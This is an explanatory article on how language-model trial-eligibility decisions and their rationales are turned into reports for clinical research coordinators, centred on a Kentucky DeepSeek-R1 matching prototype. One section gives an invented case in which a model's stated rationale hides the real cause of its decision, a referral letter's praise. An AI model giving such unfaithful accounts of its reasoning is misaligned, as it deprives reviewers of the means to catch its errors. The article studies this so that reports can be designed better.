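# Showing a model's reasoning to clinical reviewers: structured outputs presented as reports

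## Reasoning traces, rationales and the people who review them

A clinical trial admits only patients who meet all of its inclusion criteria, such as a particular diagnosis or a blood count above some level, and none of its exclusion criteria, such as a recent operation. Before anyone asks a patient to join, somebody has to compare the patient's medical record with these criteria. Several research groups have built systems in which a large language model (the kind of AI program behind ChatGPT and Claude) makes the comparison first and returns its decisions with reasons. A second program turns this output into a report, and a person reads the report and decides what to do. The reasons are meant to help this person catch the model's mistakes, but they could also make a mistake look well founded.

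### Checking a patient against a trial

Research staff call the early part of this work eligibility prescreening. *Clinical researchers’ insights on key data for eligibility screening in clinical studies* (Idnay, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) describes how, before the patient gives informed consent, a staff member reads the medical record, talks to the patient or a caregiver, and consults the principal investigator, who leads the trial at that hospital.

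Screening patients for cancer trials can involve a lot of reading. For *The Truth Is, We Must Miss Some*, La Rosa, Vaterkowski and colleagues (2024) interviewed 25 people involved in French cancer trials, who described two passes. The first is a quick check of the patient's day-to-day functioning, other serious illnesses, tumour site and stage, and earlier treatments. In the second, a research assistant checks the full record against every criterion, with the investigator's help. One oncologist said a trial usually has 60 criteria. Some require judgement; for example, two clinicians can rate the same patient's functional status differently. The interviewees used "prescreening" only for the quick pass, whereas developers of AI tools use it for any check of the record against the criteria before formal enrolment. In *Translating evidence into practice*, an account of adapting the matching program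 TrialGPT to real hospital screening, coordinators estimated that manual review took about 20 minutes per patient, and complex cases took more searching.

The reviewers are mostly clinical research coordinators. In its *Use Case* on AI for trial criteria, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American body that writes guidance on medical AI, describes coordinators as licensed nurses and clinical research professionals. It lists them first among the intended users, followed by oncologists, investigators and other researchers. Idnay and colleagues surveyed 150 research staff, of whom 57% were coordinators and 20% were research assistants. Half had a bachelor's degree and about a third had a master's, and their average age was 30. They looked above all for the patient's age, medication list and medical history. So the reviewers can read a chart and a trial protocol well, but their job has never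 required them to know how a language model works.

Coordinators do not carry the final responsibility. *Navigating the challenges of clinical trial professionals in the healthcare sector* explains that a coordinator works under the immediate direction of a principal investigator. The international rules for good clinical practice, summarised in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Additional Requirements for Clinical Trials (ICH-GCP)*, allow the investigator to delegate trial tasks. However, La Rosa and colleagues' interviewees still held the investigator responsible for the whole screening process.

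For each criterion, the reviewer must decide whether the patient meets it, fails it, or has too little in their record to tell. The next decision is whether to go ahead with the patient, stop, or find the missing information. If staff wrongly let a patient through, the patient may get as far as consent and screening before learning that they were never eligible, which Idnay and colleagues count as avoidable distress. A patient wrongly ruled out may lose a treatment option, and the error would probably go unnoticed because nobody has much reason to reopen a file marked "not eligible".

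### Where a model's reasons come from

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. The model takes in the instructions, the patient's record, the criterion and whatever it has already written, then calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

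A model keeps no log of why it reached a decision, so it has nothing to copy from when prompted for an explanation. It generates a likely explanation instead. The explanation a reviewer reads may well be true, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that.

A model that writes out its working before it answers can use that working, much as people use scratch paper, because earlier text feeds into every later calculation. Developers train reasoning models to do this. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company's guide for software developers, describes the working as restating the question, trying approaches, checking intermediate results and abandoning what fails. OpenAI says it can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. At roughly three English words to four tokens, the upper end is the length of a novella.

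### Three texts with one name

People use "the model's reasoning" for three different texts. An invented case shows how much they can differ. A diabetes trial requires an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR, a measure of kidney function) of at least 45 in the three months before enrolment. The patient's record has two results from that period, 52 in January and 43 during a hospital stay for gastroenteritis in late March. The discharge letter mentions that kidney function recovered but gives no number. The protocol does not specify which result counts.

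The reasoning trace is the raw intermediate text that the model generates before its answer. Here it might run:

> Need eGFR 45 or more, last 3 months. January 52, fine. Wait, there's a 43 on 28 March. Below the limit. But she was in hospital with gastroenteritis, probably dehydrated. Letter: recovered, no value. Protocol doesn't specify latest result. Could mark as needing more information. January looks like her baseline, so go with met.

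The rationale is a short statement of reasons that the model writes as part of the answer itself:

> Baseline eGFR is 52, above the required 45.

The reasoning summary is a shortened version of the trace, which a model writes for readers:

> Compared the patient's kidney results with the trial's threshold, considered a recent illness, and concluded that the criterion is met.

A coordinator who had read the trace would probably ask for a new blood test. The rationale gives no reason to ask for one, though every word of it is defensible. The summary suggests an illness but omits the only number that matters.

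Traces, rationales and summaries also differ in origin. A model can write a rationale with or without first producing a trace, whereas a summary requires a trace and a further step of selecting from it. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) makes a related distinction between the trace and its "representation", the form in which users see it. Software labels tend to blur these distinctions. For example, in the trial-matching system described in *Toward an AI Reasoning-Enabled System for Patient-Clinical Trial Matching* (Leach, Klusty and colleagues, 2025), the model produces a trace between special tags and then an answer with short rationales in fields named "reasoning".

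### What the AI companies let users see

Hospitals cannot print reasoning traces from the largest American companies' models because those companies do not provide them. According to Anthropic's documentation, which covers models as recent as Claude Fable 5.2, no setting returns the raw chain of thought (another name for the trace). Developers can get a summary written by a different model, though on the newer models they must request it. Anthropic says it summarises the reasoning to prevent misuse. It also warns that, on several current models, the service may refuse a request to write out the full internal reasoning in the answer. Developers could instead include a field for a brief justification, which is a more modest request and presumably an acceptable one.

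OpenAI, whose guide covers GPT-6.2 Astra, likewise withholds the raw reasoning tokens and provides a summary only on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the same arrangement for the Gemini 3 and 2.5 models, which return only the final output by default and can optionally include summaries. Google Cloud's *Thinking*, written for business customers, is confusing on this point. Its introduction says users can view "the full thinking process" in the Agent Studio tool, but a later passage says the tool displays a summary.

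DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, returns the chain of thought in a separate field next to the answer, according to its *Thinking Mode*. Hospitals can also run DeepSeek's openly released models on their own computers, as Leach and colleagues do with DeepSeek-R1 to keep patient data in-house, and can then store or show the whole trace. With Claude, GPT or the Gemini models in Google's guide, however, anything under the heading "reasoning" in a clinical report has to be a rationale or a summary.

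### JSON and the schema

Most of these systems do not ask the model for a finished report. They ask for JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields and lists which programs can read. The answer to the kidney question could look like this:

```
{
  "criterion": "eGFR of at least 45 in the past 3 months",
  "status": "met",
  "reasoning": "Baseline eGFR is 52, above the required 45."
}
```

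Each field's name is to the left of the colon and its content is to the right. A schema specifies which fields an output must contain and which values they may take. For this example, it might require all three fields and allow only "met", "not met" or "not enough information" as a status. Some systems check the output against the schema afterwards, while others enforce the schema as the model writes, using constrained decoding to block every token that would break it.

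Structured outputs have practical advantages for a hospital. If a trial has 60 criteria, a program can confirm that the output has 60 entries, each with a permitted status, and can run the model again if one is missing. The entries go straight into a database, so if the trial's sponsor later lowers the kidney threshold to 40, staff can find everyone who failed that criterion without rereading charts. Leach and colleagues also give each assessment an audit trail with its date, the patient and trial identifiers, and the versions of the model and prompt template. Someone who finds a wrong decision months later can then work out what produced it.

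None of these checks assesses the medical content. The entry above satisfies any reasonable schema even though the March result is missing.

JSON is also unsuitable for showing to a coordinator. Sixty criteria with three fields each make 180 fields, wrapped in braces and quotation marks, in an order chosen by the programmer. A reviewer who spends effort finding the status of criterion 41 has less left for checking whether it is right. A renderer, the program that turns the JSON into a Word, PDF or web report, removes that burden. It also lets someone choose what the reviewer sees first and what stays in the database.

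### Convincing reasons, true reasons and good decisions

Plausibility and faithfulness are separate qualities of a rationale. A rationale is plausible to the degree that its stated reasons convince a reader, and faithful to the degree that those reasons produced the decision. A reader can judge plausibility from the rationale alone but needs evidence about the model to judge faithfulness.

Suppose another patient in the same invented trial has a single eGFR result, 52, and a referral letter that calls her an excellent candidate for the study. The model returns "met", with the rationale that 52 is above 45. An engineer changes the result to 38 and runs the model again. It still returns "met", this time with a remark about stable kidney function. When the engineer keeps the 38 but deletes the compliment from the letter, the status changes to "not met". The model's decision depended on the compliment,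 so the first rationale was unfaithful, although it was plausible and accurate about the patient.

A faithful rationale would have been "met, because the referring doctor recommends her", and any coordinator would have rejected it at once. Faithful rationales are useful partly because they let reviewers see when a reason is bad. An unfaithful rationale replaces the bad reason with a respectable one, so the reviewer loses the best clue that the model reasoned badly.

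Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, caution against treating reasoning traces as faithful accounts of the computation behind a model's answer. Traces look like a record of the model at work, and readers tend to take them for one.

A hospital ultimately wants appropriate reliance, which means that the reviewer accepts the model's output when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance is easy to confuse with trust. For example, a coordinator might review 100 of the model's answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Each answer is either "met" or "not met", so rejecting an answer corrects it if it was wrong and introduces an error if it was right. The coordinator reviews this batch without rationales and then reviews a comparable batch with them.

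| | Without rationales | With rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 60 | 68 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 10 | 18 |
| All answers accepted (of 100) | 70 | 86 |
| Correct final decisions (of 100) | 70 | 70 |

Acceptance has risen from 70 to 86, and a questionnaire would probably show a happier user. The number of correct decisions has not changed, because the user accepted eight more right answers and eight more wrong ones.

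This shows in the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong model answers that a reader accepts as right, which rises from 50% to 90%. Palod and colleagues use a similarly named measure with a different denominator. Their "false trust" is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which in this example rises from 10 in 70 (14%) to 18 in 86 (21%). The two measures can differ widely when the model is usually right. If 2 answers in 100 are wrong and the coordinator accepts everything unread, false trust is 2% and the false acceptance rate is 100%.

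## How a structured output becomes a clinical report

Leach and colleagues describe a University of Kentucky system that turns a medical record into a finished report. DeepSeek-R1 first extracts facts from the record. A program uses these facts to search ClinicalTrials.gov, the American trial registry, and DeepSeek-R1 then compares the patient with each trial found. Finally, a Python script converts the model's JSON into Word and PDF files. The system is a prototype, and so far its patient records are synthetic, written by an AI.

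### From the record to a list of trials

Extraction fills in 14 fields. Four are mainly for finding trials: the precise diagnosis, a simpler version of it, its synonyms, and broader search terms. The other ten are demographics, current treatment, past treatment, biomarkers, performance status, laboratory values, comorbidities, family history, treatment goals, and a catch-all for other facts that affect eligibility, such as smoking.

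Leach and colleagues write the instructions in a prompt template with blanks that a program fills with each patient's data, so the model gets the same rules for every patient. Staff experienced in trial matching helped design the template. Under one rule, the model looks for the diagnosis near the top of a document, after words like "Diagnosis", and answers "Need more info" if it finds nothing clear.

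The system searches ClinicalTrials.gov, which matches keywords and does not recognise different names for the same disease. Early versions extracted correct but very specific diagnoses, such as "adenocarcinoma of the bronchus", and found few trials. The registry may list the same disease as "non-small cell lung cancer". The current version searches several times, moving from the precise diagnosis to broader terms, and keeps trials that are recruiting in the United States and accept patients of the right age and sex. On average it finds 950 trials per patient, about ten times as many as before the team added synonyms.

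The team accepted many irrelevant trials to miss fewer relevant ones, reasoning that a model does the first round of screening. A person still has to review every trial the model fails to rule out.

### Assessing each trial

A second template combines the extracted facts with the details of one trial. The model checks demographics first, then the inclusion criteria, then the exclusion criteria. For each judgement it writes a rationale and states how certain it is. It also points out missing information, suggests follow-up, and gives the patient one of four overall statuses for that trial:

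- **Eligible Now** means that the patient meets all the key criteria.
- **Could Be Eligible in Future** means that the patient fails something today but may pass later.
- **Not Eligible** means that the patient fails key criteria.
- **Need More Information** means that the data do not settle the matter.

The model uses the same four labels for individual criteria, which reads a little oddly. "Eligible Now" beside the biomarker criterion means only that biomarkers are no obstacle.

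### The pancreatic cancer example

Leach and colleagues illustrate the output with a synthetic patient who has borderline resectable pancreatic adenocarcinoma and has completed one two-week cycle of FOLFIRINOX chemotherapy. The trial, NCT05764720 (ARTIA-Pancreas), tests whether replanning high-dose radiotherapy at every session to fit that day's anatomy causes less serious gastrointestinal toxicity than earlier treatment did (Henke, Kim and colleagues, *Stereotactic Adaptive Radiation Therapy for Borderline Resectable or Locally Advanced Pancreatic Cancer*, 2026).

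Here is a shortened version of the model's JSON, with simpler field names, reworded rationales, and three lists of criteria merged into one. The metadata values are invented.

```
{
  "metadata": {
    "patient": "SYN-07", "trial": "NCT05764720",
    "date": "2025-09-12", "model": "DeepSeek-R1", "template": "v3"
  },
  "summary": {
    "status": "Could Be Eligible in Future",
    "confidence": "MEDIUM"
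  },
  "criteria": [
    { "name": "Primary diagnosis",
      "status": "Eligible Now",
      "reasoning": "Borderline resectable tumour, stage IIB, fits the trial" },
    { "name": "Biomarkers",
      "status": "Eligible Now",
      "reasoning": "KRAS G12D found; trial sets no biomarker rule" },
    { "name": "Prior therapy",
      "status": "Could Be Eligible in Future",
      "reasoning": "Needs 2 months of chemotherapy, has had 2 weeks" },
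    { "name": "Exclusion: gross invasion of stomach or duodenum",
      "status": "Need More Information",
      "reasoning": "No imaging details in the patient data" }
  ],
  "next_steps": [
    "Finish 2 months of FOLFIRINOX (now in cycle 1 of 12)",
    "Check that chemotherapy can pause for radiotherapy",
    "Get imaging of the tumour and neighbouring organs",
    "Test breath-hold (at least 20 seconds)"
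  ],
  "missing_data": [
    "Distance to trial site", "Imaging of tumour anatomy", "Breath-hold ability"
  ]
}
```

The Kentucky reports give the overall decision first and the evidence and reasons in later sections. Leach and colleagues publish the JSON but no finished page, so the layout below is a reconstruction:

```
Patient SYN-07                              Trial NCT05764720

COULD BE ELIGIBLE IN FUTURE                Confidence: medium

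NEXT STEPS
  1. Finish 2 months of FOLFIRINOX (now in cycle 1 of 12)
  2. Check that chemotherapy can pause for radiotherapy
  3. Get imaging of the tumour and neighbouring organs
  4. Test breath-hold (at least 20 seconds)

MISSING DATA
  Distance to trial site; imaging of tumour anatomy;
  breath-hold ability

CRITERIA
  Primary diagnosis                 Eligible now
    Borderline resectable tumour, stage IIB, fits the trial
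  Biomarkers                        Eligible now
    KRAS G12D found; trial sets no biomarker rule
  Prior therapy                     Could be eligible in future
    Needs 2 months of chemotherapy, has had 2 weeks
  Exclusion: gross invasion of
  stomach or duodenum               Need more information
    No imaging details in the patient data

AUDIT
  Assessed 12 September 2025; DeepSeek-R1; template v3
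```

A renderer for this page needs only a few lines. The following pseudo-code is an illustration and not the Kentucky team's script:

```
data = read("assessment.json")
page = new document

page.title(data.summary.status)
page.line("Confidence: " + data.summary.confidence)
page.numbered_list("Next steps", data.next_steps)
page.list("Missing data", data.missing_data)

for each item in data.criteria:
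    page.row(item.name, item.status)
    page.small_text(item.reasoning)

page.footer(data.metadata)
save page as Word and PDF
```

This program copies text from fields to places on a page. It would print "ELIGIBLE NOW" in large type above four failed criteria without raising an error.

The rationales match the criteria fairly well in Mayo Clinic's *Stereotactic Adaptive Radiation Therapy Of Borderline Resectable Pancreatic Cancer An Individualized Approach*, a public listing for the same trial. For example, the model wrote that there was no biomarker criterion, and the listing has none. Two of the rationales omit information that a coordinator could use.

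The trial requires two months of chemotherapy before the planned start of radiotherapy. The model's rationale includes the two months but omits that they are counted back from that planned start. This patient is about six weeks short, so a site could arguably start talking to her now and schedule radiotherapy for after she completes the two months.

The listing also allows either radiology or endoscopy to establish invasion of the stomach or duodenum, but the model's rationale mentions only imaging. Many patients with pancreatic cancer have an endoscopic ultrasound for their biopsy. A coordinator who relied on the rationale could look for a scan when an endoscopy report already contained the answer.

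### Testing the headline

The four criteria in the example have three different statuses among them, but the report has room for only one headline. Leach and colleagues define four possible statuses but give no rule for combining them, so the model chooses the headline.

A simple rule would list the statuses in order of priority and take the first one that any criterion has. "Not Eligible" should presumably come first and "Eligible Now" last. The order of the middle two is open, and here it decides the result:

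| Order of priority | Headline for this patient |
|---|---|
| Not Eligible, **Could Be Eligible in Future**, Need More Information, Eligible Now | Could Be Eligible in Future |
| Not Eligible, **Need More Information**, Could Be Eligible in Future, Eligible Now | Need More Information |

Both headlines fit the definitions. In favour of the model's choice, the patient has not had enough chemotherapy, so no scan result could make her eligible today. But if the tumour has grown into the duodenum, more chemotherapy will not make her eligible either. Leach and colleagues acknowledge that an unfavourable result on any of the open questions would rule her out however long she waits, and they give this as the reason for the "medium" confidence.

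The choice matters because people act on headlines. A busy coordinator who reads "Could Be Eligible in Future" may set a reminder for six weeks' time, while one who reads "Need More Information" would more likely check the radiology system that afternoon. Checking seems better here. Doctors judge whether a pancreatic tumour is borderline resectable mainly from a CT scan, so a real patient with this diagnosis would almost certainly have one on file.

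As a general rule, though, putting "Need More Information" first would work badly. Routine notes hardly ever record whether a patient can hold their breath for 20 seconds. In any trial with a criterion like that, every patient not ruled out for another reason would get the same headline, so reviewers couldn't use it to decide which reports to read first. Two lines would probably work better, one for what keeps the patient out of the trial today (six more weeks of chemotherapy) and one for what nobody has checked (invasion, breath-hold, pausing chemotherapy).

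A team also has to decide whether the model or a program should produce the headline. Either can give some criteria more weight than others, but a program needs somebody to write the weights down first. Morrison, Sushil and Young (2025), in *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models*, note that demanding a match on every criterion often excludes patients who may still be eligible. One team in their review got better results by giving important criteria more weight.

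Models are also unreliable at following a stated rule. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tests this with two trial-matching prompts, each run on GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The rule covered what to assume when a record leaves something out. The models reached the verdict the rule required in 63% to 70% of cases without seeing the rule and in 65% to 68% with it in the prompt, so stating it made almost no difference. Even when given the most help, with a separate step having already applied the rule to each criterion, the models drew the wrong overall conclusion in 19% to 29% of cases. Newer models may well do better, and the test used two verdicts where the Kentucky system has four. Still, a few lines of ordinary code would follow the rule every time, as would the logic solver that the paper proposes for making the decision.

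Programs and models make different kinds of mistakes. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* (Kern, 2026) describes a system in which a model extracts seven facts and a fixed set of rules labels the patient eligible, not eligible or ambiguous. In one batch of synthetic patients, more than half of the labels disagreed with the answer key. The rules recognised "pancreatic adenocarcinoma" but not "pancreatic cancer". Kern added the second term, and the final run matched the answer key in all 90 cases. This mostly shows that the program works as Kern designed it, since the test cases came from the same seven criteria as the rules. Still, the mistake was easy to find and needed fixing only once, whereas a developer working with an inconsistent model has no such specific error to correct.

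For a report like the Kentucky one, it makes sense for the model to assess individual criteria and the program to work out the headline. The model could still output its own headline, and the renderer could print a warning when it differs from the program's. In the published JSON, the model's headline also comes before the criteria, and the order in which a model fills in fields can affect its answer.

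Human authors also have trouble keeping a summary consistent with the details. In *RadCoT* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), radiologists sorted 1,170 known errors in reports from a Beijing hospital. In 230 of them (19.7%), the findings section did not agree with the impression, the short conclusion at the end. For example, a liver cyst appeared in the findings but not in the impression. The 19.7% is a share of the errors the hospital caught, so it does not show how often a typical report has the problem.

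### What drops out along the way

Leach and colleagues write that their reports preserve the model's reasoning chains, which let clinicians "trace the logical pathway" to a decision. In the published example, the longest rationale has twelve words. The excerpt doesn't include the trace between the model's "think" tags or a field for it, so the reports seem to preserve the rationales rather than the trace.

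Some shortening is unavoidable, because even 500 words of working per trial would come to 475,000 words for one patient across 950 trials. But the rationale contains the model's result, so a reviewer can't use it to trace the reasoning. If the model considered that "no imaging details" might mean "no invasion" and then rejected that reading, the reviewer won't see this in the report. A link from the report to the stored trace would help in the occasional case that someone wants to dispute.

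The extraction step also drops information before the model assesses eligibility. The assessment step works from the 14 extracted categories, and none of them is for imaging findings. Suppose a patient's CT report states that the duodenum is clear of tumour. Unless the model saved that sentence under the diagnosis or in the catch-all category, the assessment step would have no imaging details and would request more information. Its rationale would accurately describe the extracted data but be misleading about the patient. The reviewer cannot tell from the page whether the hospital never recorded the finding or the extraction step dropped it.

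Source citations would help a great deal, because without them a reviewer who doubts a rationale has to search the record from scratch, which the system is meant to make unnecessary. Leach and colleagues plan to give the report date and page number for each extracted fact, but the version they describe does not do so yet.

| Step | What is lost | What is gained |
|---|---|---|
| Record to 14 categories | Facts that fit no category; where each fact came from | A short patient summary in a standard form |
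| Trace to rationale | Options the model rejected; its doubts; evidence on the other side | A reason for each criterion that takes seconds to read |
| Rationale to criterion status | Why the information is missing, or how narrowly the patient fails | A label that a program can count and sort |
| Criterion statuses to headline | Disagreement between the criteria | A quick way to choose which reports to open |
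| JSON to page | Any field the renderer skips | A familiar layout with the decision at the top |

The confidence rating "medium" also compresses several open questions about scans, breathing and treatment breaks into one word. A reader who sees only that word could reasonably take it as doubt about the diagnosis.

### What the Kentucky team tested

Leach and colleagues ran the system on 30 synthetic patients. To make the records more like real ones, they left out some fields and mixed free text, tables and PDF-style layouts. The system made 28,575 patient-trial assessments and labelled 25,192 (88%) "Not Eligible". Sixteen patients had at least one trial marked "Eligible Now". One with Hodgkin lymphoma had eight matches among more than 5,000 trials, while another with a rare salivary gland cancer had one among nearly 800.

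The team considers the mostly "Not Eligible" results clinically plausible and concludes that the system works as intended. The results show that the software can process many trials and produce usable files. They are very little evidence that the decisions are right, because a system that wrongly rejected half of the suitable trials would also produce mostly "Not Eligible". The paper has no accuracy figure because it does not compare the model's answers with an expert's. No coordinators tried out the reports. The next stage is expert review of real patients.

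Leach and colleagues want reviewers to concentrate on confident matches and ambiguous cases instead of checking every assessment. Excluding the "Not Eligible" group still leaves 3,383 assessments, or about 113 per patient. No coordinator will closely read 113 reports for one patient, let alone the 840 or so for trials the model rejected. For most trials, the headline is therefore the only part of the model's output that can influence what happens to the patient.

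### Earlier reports that put the answer first

Clinical reports used headlines long before language models existed. The Australian Department of Health's *Promoting and Expanding the Structured Reporting of Cancer (SRC)* (2013) lists the pathologist Paul Valenstein's four design principles for pathology reports: headlines that emphasise the key findings, a consistent layout, a suitable density of information and less clutter. In software design, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman similarly recommended in 1996 showing users an overview first and the details when they ask for them.

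The layout suits the way doctors read. Brown, Marquard and colleagues (2014), in *What do physicians read (and ignore) in electronic progress notes?*, tracked the eyes of ten hospital doctors as they read three notes. The doctors spent the most time on the section headed "Impression and Plan" and very little on medication lists, vital signs or laboratory results. When they then gave verbal handoffs, only 9% of the content came from outside that section. Doctors describe themselves as more thorough. In a survey covered by *Radiology reports*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, 60% to 73% of referring physicians said they read the whole report, depending on the type of scan.

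A summary at the top therefore saves readers some searching, but it may also keep many of them from reaching a line that contradicts it, such as the fourth criterion in the Kentucky example.

Most research on report formats compares structured reports, which have fixed headings or fields, with free text. The two formats differ in more than where information appears, so these studies are only indirect evidence about summary-first reports. Structure can make reports more complete. In a Dutch national study of stomach and oesophageal cancer, *Synoptic reporting increases quality of upper gastrointestinal cancer pathology reports*, 56.4% of narrative reports were complete, compared with 97.0% of those that followed a standard list of items. Poorly designed forms can have the opposite effect. In Wake Forest University School of Medicine's *Structured Reporting Software Creates Less Complete and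 Accurate Radiology Reports* (2009), choosing standard phrases from a menu made radiology reports less complete and less accurate than free text.

A JSON schema can enforce completeness, but what the reader learns from the report is harder to control, and the evidence on whether structure helps is mixed. Sistrom and Honeyman-Buck (2005), in *Free Text Versus Structured Format*, gave 16 senior medical students radiology reports in one format or the other and asked them multiple-choice questions about the cases. According to AuntMinnie's *Format no factor in report efficiency*, the format made no significant difference to their scores or speed. But AuntMinnieEurope's *Clinicians glean more from structured radiology reports* covers a 2017 conference talk by Bryan Buckley, a Dublin researcher who found that clinicians remembered both the findings and the diagnosis better after reading structured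 reports.

Readers often like structured reports more than they benefit from them. In *Structured reporting of B-mode, color Doppler, and CEUS in testicular tumor assessment*, urologists found structured ultrasound reports easier to read and to extract information from, but their clinical decisions and surgical plans were about the same with either format. *Multidisciplinary attitudes towards LLM-structured oncologic CT reports* (Busch, Marka and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the Kentucky system because a language model restructured the reports. The study's 66 readers rated the model's versions higher on 11 of 12 questions, with especially large gains for clinical usefulness and for finding information. The eight oncologists, who most resemble the people who would act on such reports, did not rate the model's versions significantly higher on any question, although eight people are too few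 to rule out an improvement. All the readers also saw the free-text versions first, so practice may explain some of the difference.

Referring physicians don't always prefer structured reports. In *Impact of structured reporting on interpretability of PSMA PET/CT*, a study of prostate cancer scans, they found information easy to extract from 69% of free-text reports but 50% of structured ones. They also trusted the free-text reports more, rating them 5.77 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.90 for the structured reports. Their lower trust may have been justified, because 54% of the structured reports had something missing, compared with 36% of the free-text reports.

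None of these studies put a wrong summary above correct details to see whether readers would notice, which is the test that matters most for a report written by a model. The closest is a 2000 pathology study by Powsner and colleagues, which the Australian Department of Health also describes. The researchers changed the spacing, highlighting, fonts and position of information in surgical pathology reports but kept the wording almost the same. Clinicians made more mistakes with the streamlined version. The researchers suspected that readers were disoriented at first and would adapt. They had based the design largely on their own taste because they could find almost no research on how people understand pathology reports.

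## What clinicians and regulators ask an explanation to provide

Designers of AI reports have more guidance than Powsner's team had. Researchers have since asked clinicians what they want from an explanation, and regulators have set out what a professional should be able to check. Most of this guidance concerns AI that predicts illness or recommends treatment, so a team building trial reports has to adapt it.

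### Understanding and trust

Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare, a hospital group in Atlanta. Most worked in intensive care or emergency departments. All 57 rated transparency as important or very important, and 79% agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases their trust. Only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights, while 79% thought overreliance on it poses risks to patients.

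Darla and colleagues take the gap between 79% and 47% to suggest that clinicians' trust depends on transparency rather than on assumed reliability. This inference seems weak, because the two statements are about different things. A clinician can think today's AI is unreliable and still believe that understanding it would help.

The survey's wording about trust is also poorly suited to measuring appropriate reliance, because understanding how a model reached a bad answer should lower a reader's trust, and none of the statements covered that. Many respondents were also rating the idea of AI without having used such a tool at work, since 61% had never used AI in clinical practice.

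### What they want to see

The interviews are more useful to a designer because people responded to something on a screen. Darla and colleagues showed 11 clinicians three pairs of mock alerts that suggested a different intravenous fluid for certain infected patients. Seven preferred a fuller explanation with a link to the study behind the recommendation.

A coordinator checking trial criteria needs to know where information came from, while a doctor choosing a fluid wants to know whether it works. Goodwin, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Study Matching*, demonstrated a prototype screening tool to eight research coordinators at the Medical University of South Carolina, who wanted a "line of sight" to where the tool had found each criterion. For example, a coordinator who reads "baseline eGFR is 52" wants to know which page the 52 came from.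 The Kentucky reports do not yet show where such values were found.

Readers also want to know what information a model does not use. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed five of the nine psychologists who screen applicants for a Danish online therapy clinic. The psychologists tried out PrISM, a small neural network that uses questionnaire answers and demographic details to predict which of four treatments an applicant needs. PrISM does not use applicants' free-text answers, and all five psychologists considered this a significant limitation. One said that the free text sometimes shows that an applicant should clearly be rejected when the scores alone suggest straightforward depression.

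A "missing data" list like Kentucky's covers facts that the model searched for and did not find, but the psychologists were complaining about a whole source that the model never received. A trial report could address this complaint in one line by listing the documents the model read and their dates.

Clinicians may not think to ask for that line. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, a systematic review, includes 16 articles on what health professionals want explained. Fourteen emphasize explanations of the model's output, and only three discuss how the data were prepared. Counting articles is a crude way to measure demand, but a reader who sees only an explanation of the output would not learn that an extraction step like Kentucky's had dropped a CT finding.

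### Uncertainty and reasons against

PrISM shows its uncertainty by running each prediction 100 times, ignoring a random 5% of the network each time. It plots the results for each treatment as a rounded shape, and wider shapes mean more disagreement between runs. The psychologists kept mixing up the words "confidence" and "uncertainty", but they read the shapes correctly. One said that the team would need to review a case if the shapes overlapped too much.

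The model in the Kentucky system writes the word "medium" for its confidence without any such procedure. Developers could run the model ten times and print how often each status came up, although a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

PrISM's screen also lists the answers that counted for and against a prediction. This helped with one of the four invented patients, whose questionnaire scores were all low. Several psychologists overlooked that he had reported a phobia until they saw it in the explanation.

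This is encouraging because the explanation led readers back to a fact in the record that they could check. However, the model was right and the readers had made the mistake. A report for clinical reviewers also has to help when the model has made the mistake.

A language model can fill in a field for evidence against its decision, but the entries would be generated text with the same weaknesses as any other rationale. PrISM's charts, by contrast, come from the scores and weights that the network uses in its calculation. The field still seems worth having. In the kidney example, the model could have listed the March result of 43 there, and the coordinator could have checked that number whether or not it had influenced the decision.

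### Short reports and the power to override

The Emory clinicians rated six factors in adopting an AI tool and gave the highest rating to not disrupting their work. One nurse wanted a short version with the studies a click away, but seven of the 11 interviewees chose the longer alert when they saw both.

In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) asked 39 nurses and physicians to assess explanations of a model that predicts when patients will deteriorate. Participants generally preferred concise formats, but nearly half wanted several types of explanation together. A short summary with expandable detail would satisfy most of these requests, though the layout readers prefer does not always help them decide.

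Clinicians also want the final say. A nurse practitioner at Emory said that "you should be able to override the tool's recommendation." Ten of the 11 interviewees preferred alerts that let clinicians opt in to a suggested change over alerts that made them opt out.

The Danish psychologists would let PrISM send clear cases straight to an interview if it also checked for suicide risk, but they did not want it to turn anyone away. One called it "problematic" to limit access to treatment based on automatic responses.

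The Kentucky design conflicts with that condition because it steers reviewers away from the trials that the model rejected. Coordinators may be free to override a rejection, but in practice they don't do so without opening the report.

In the design's defence, missing one trial among hundreds is less serious than being refused therapy, and no hospital could read every rejection. Checking a random sample of the rejections would be a reasonable compromise, and would at least let the hospital estimate how often the model wrongly rules people out.

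### Coordinators, nurses and doctors

Few studies examine what coordinators want from explanations. Goodwin and colleagues studied eight participants, all from one institution, and warn that other teams may have different priorities.

The South Carolina coordinators start with "gatekeeper" criteria, the ones that most often rule people out, and read the rest of the record only for patients who pass. They often learn which criteria these are only after screening begins, and the criteria can differ between hospitals, so they wanted to be able to change the tool's priorities later. They also suggested a watch list for patients who fail a criterion because of something that may change.

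A structured output makes both requests fairly easy to meet. The renderer can put the gatekeeper criteria first without rerunning the model, and a program can build the watch list from every assessment marked "Could Be Eligible in Future". The pancreatic cancer patient who needs six more weeks of chemotherapy would belong on that list.

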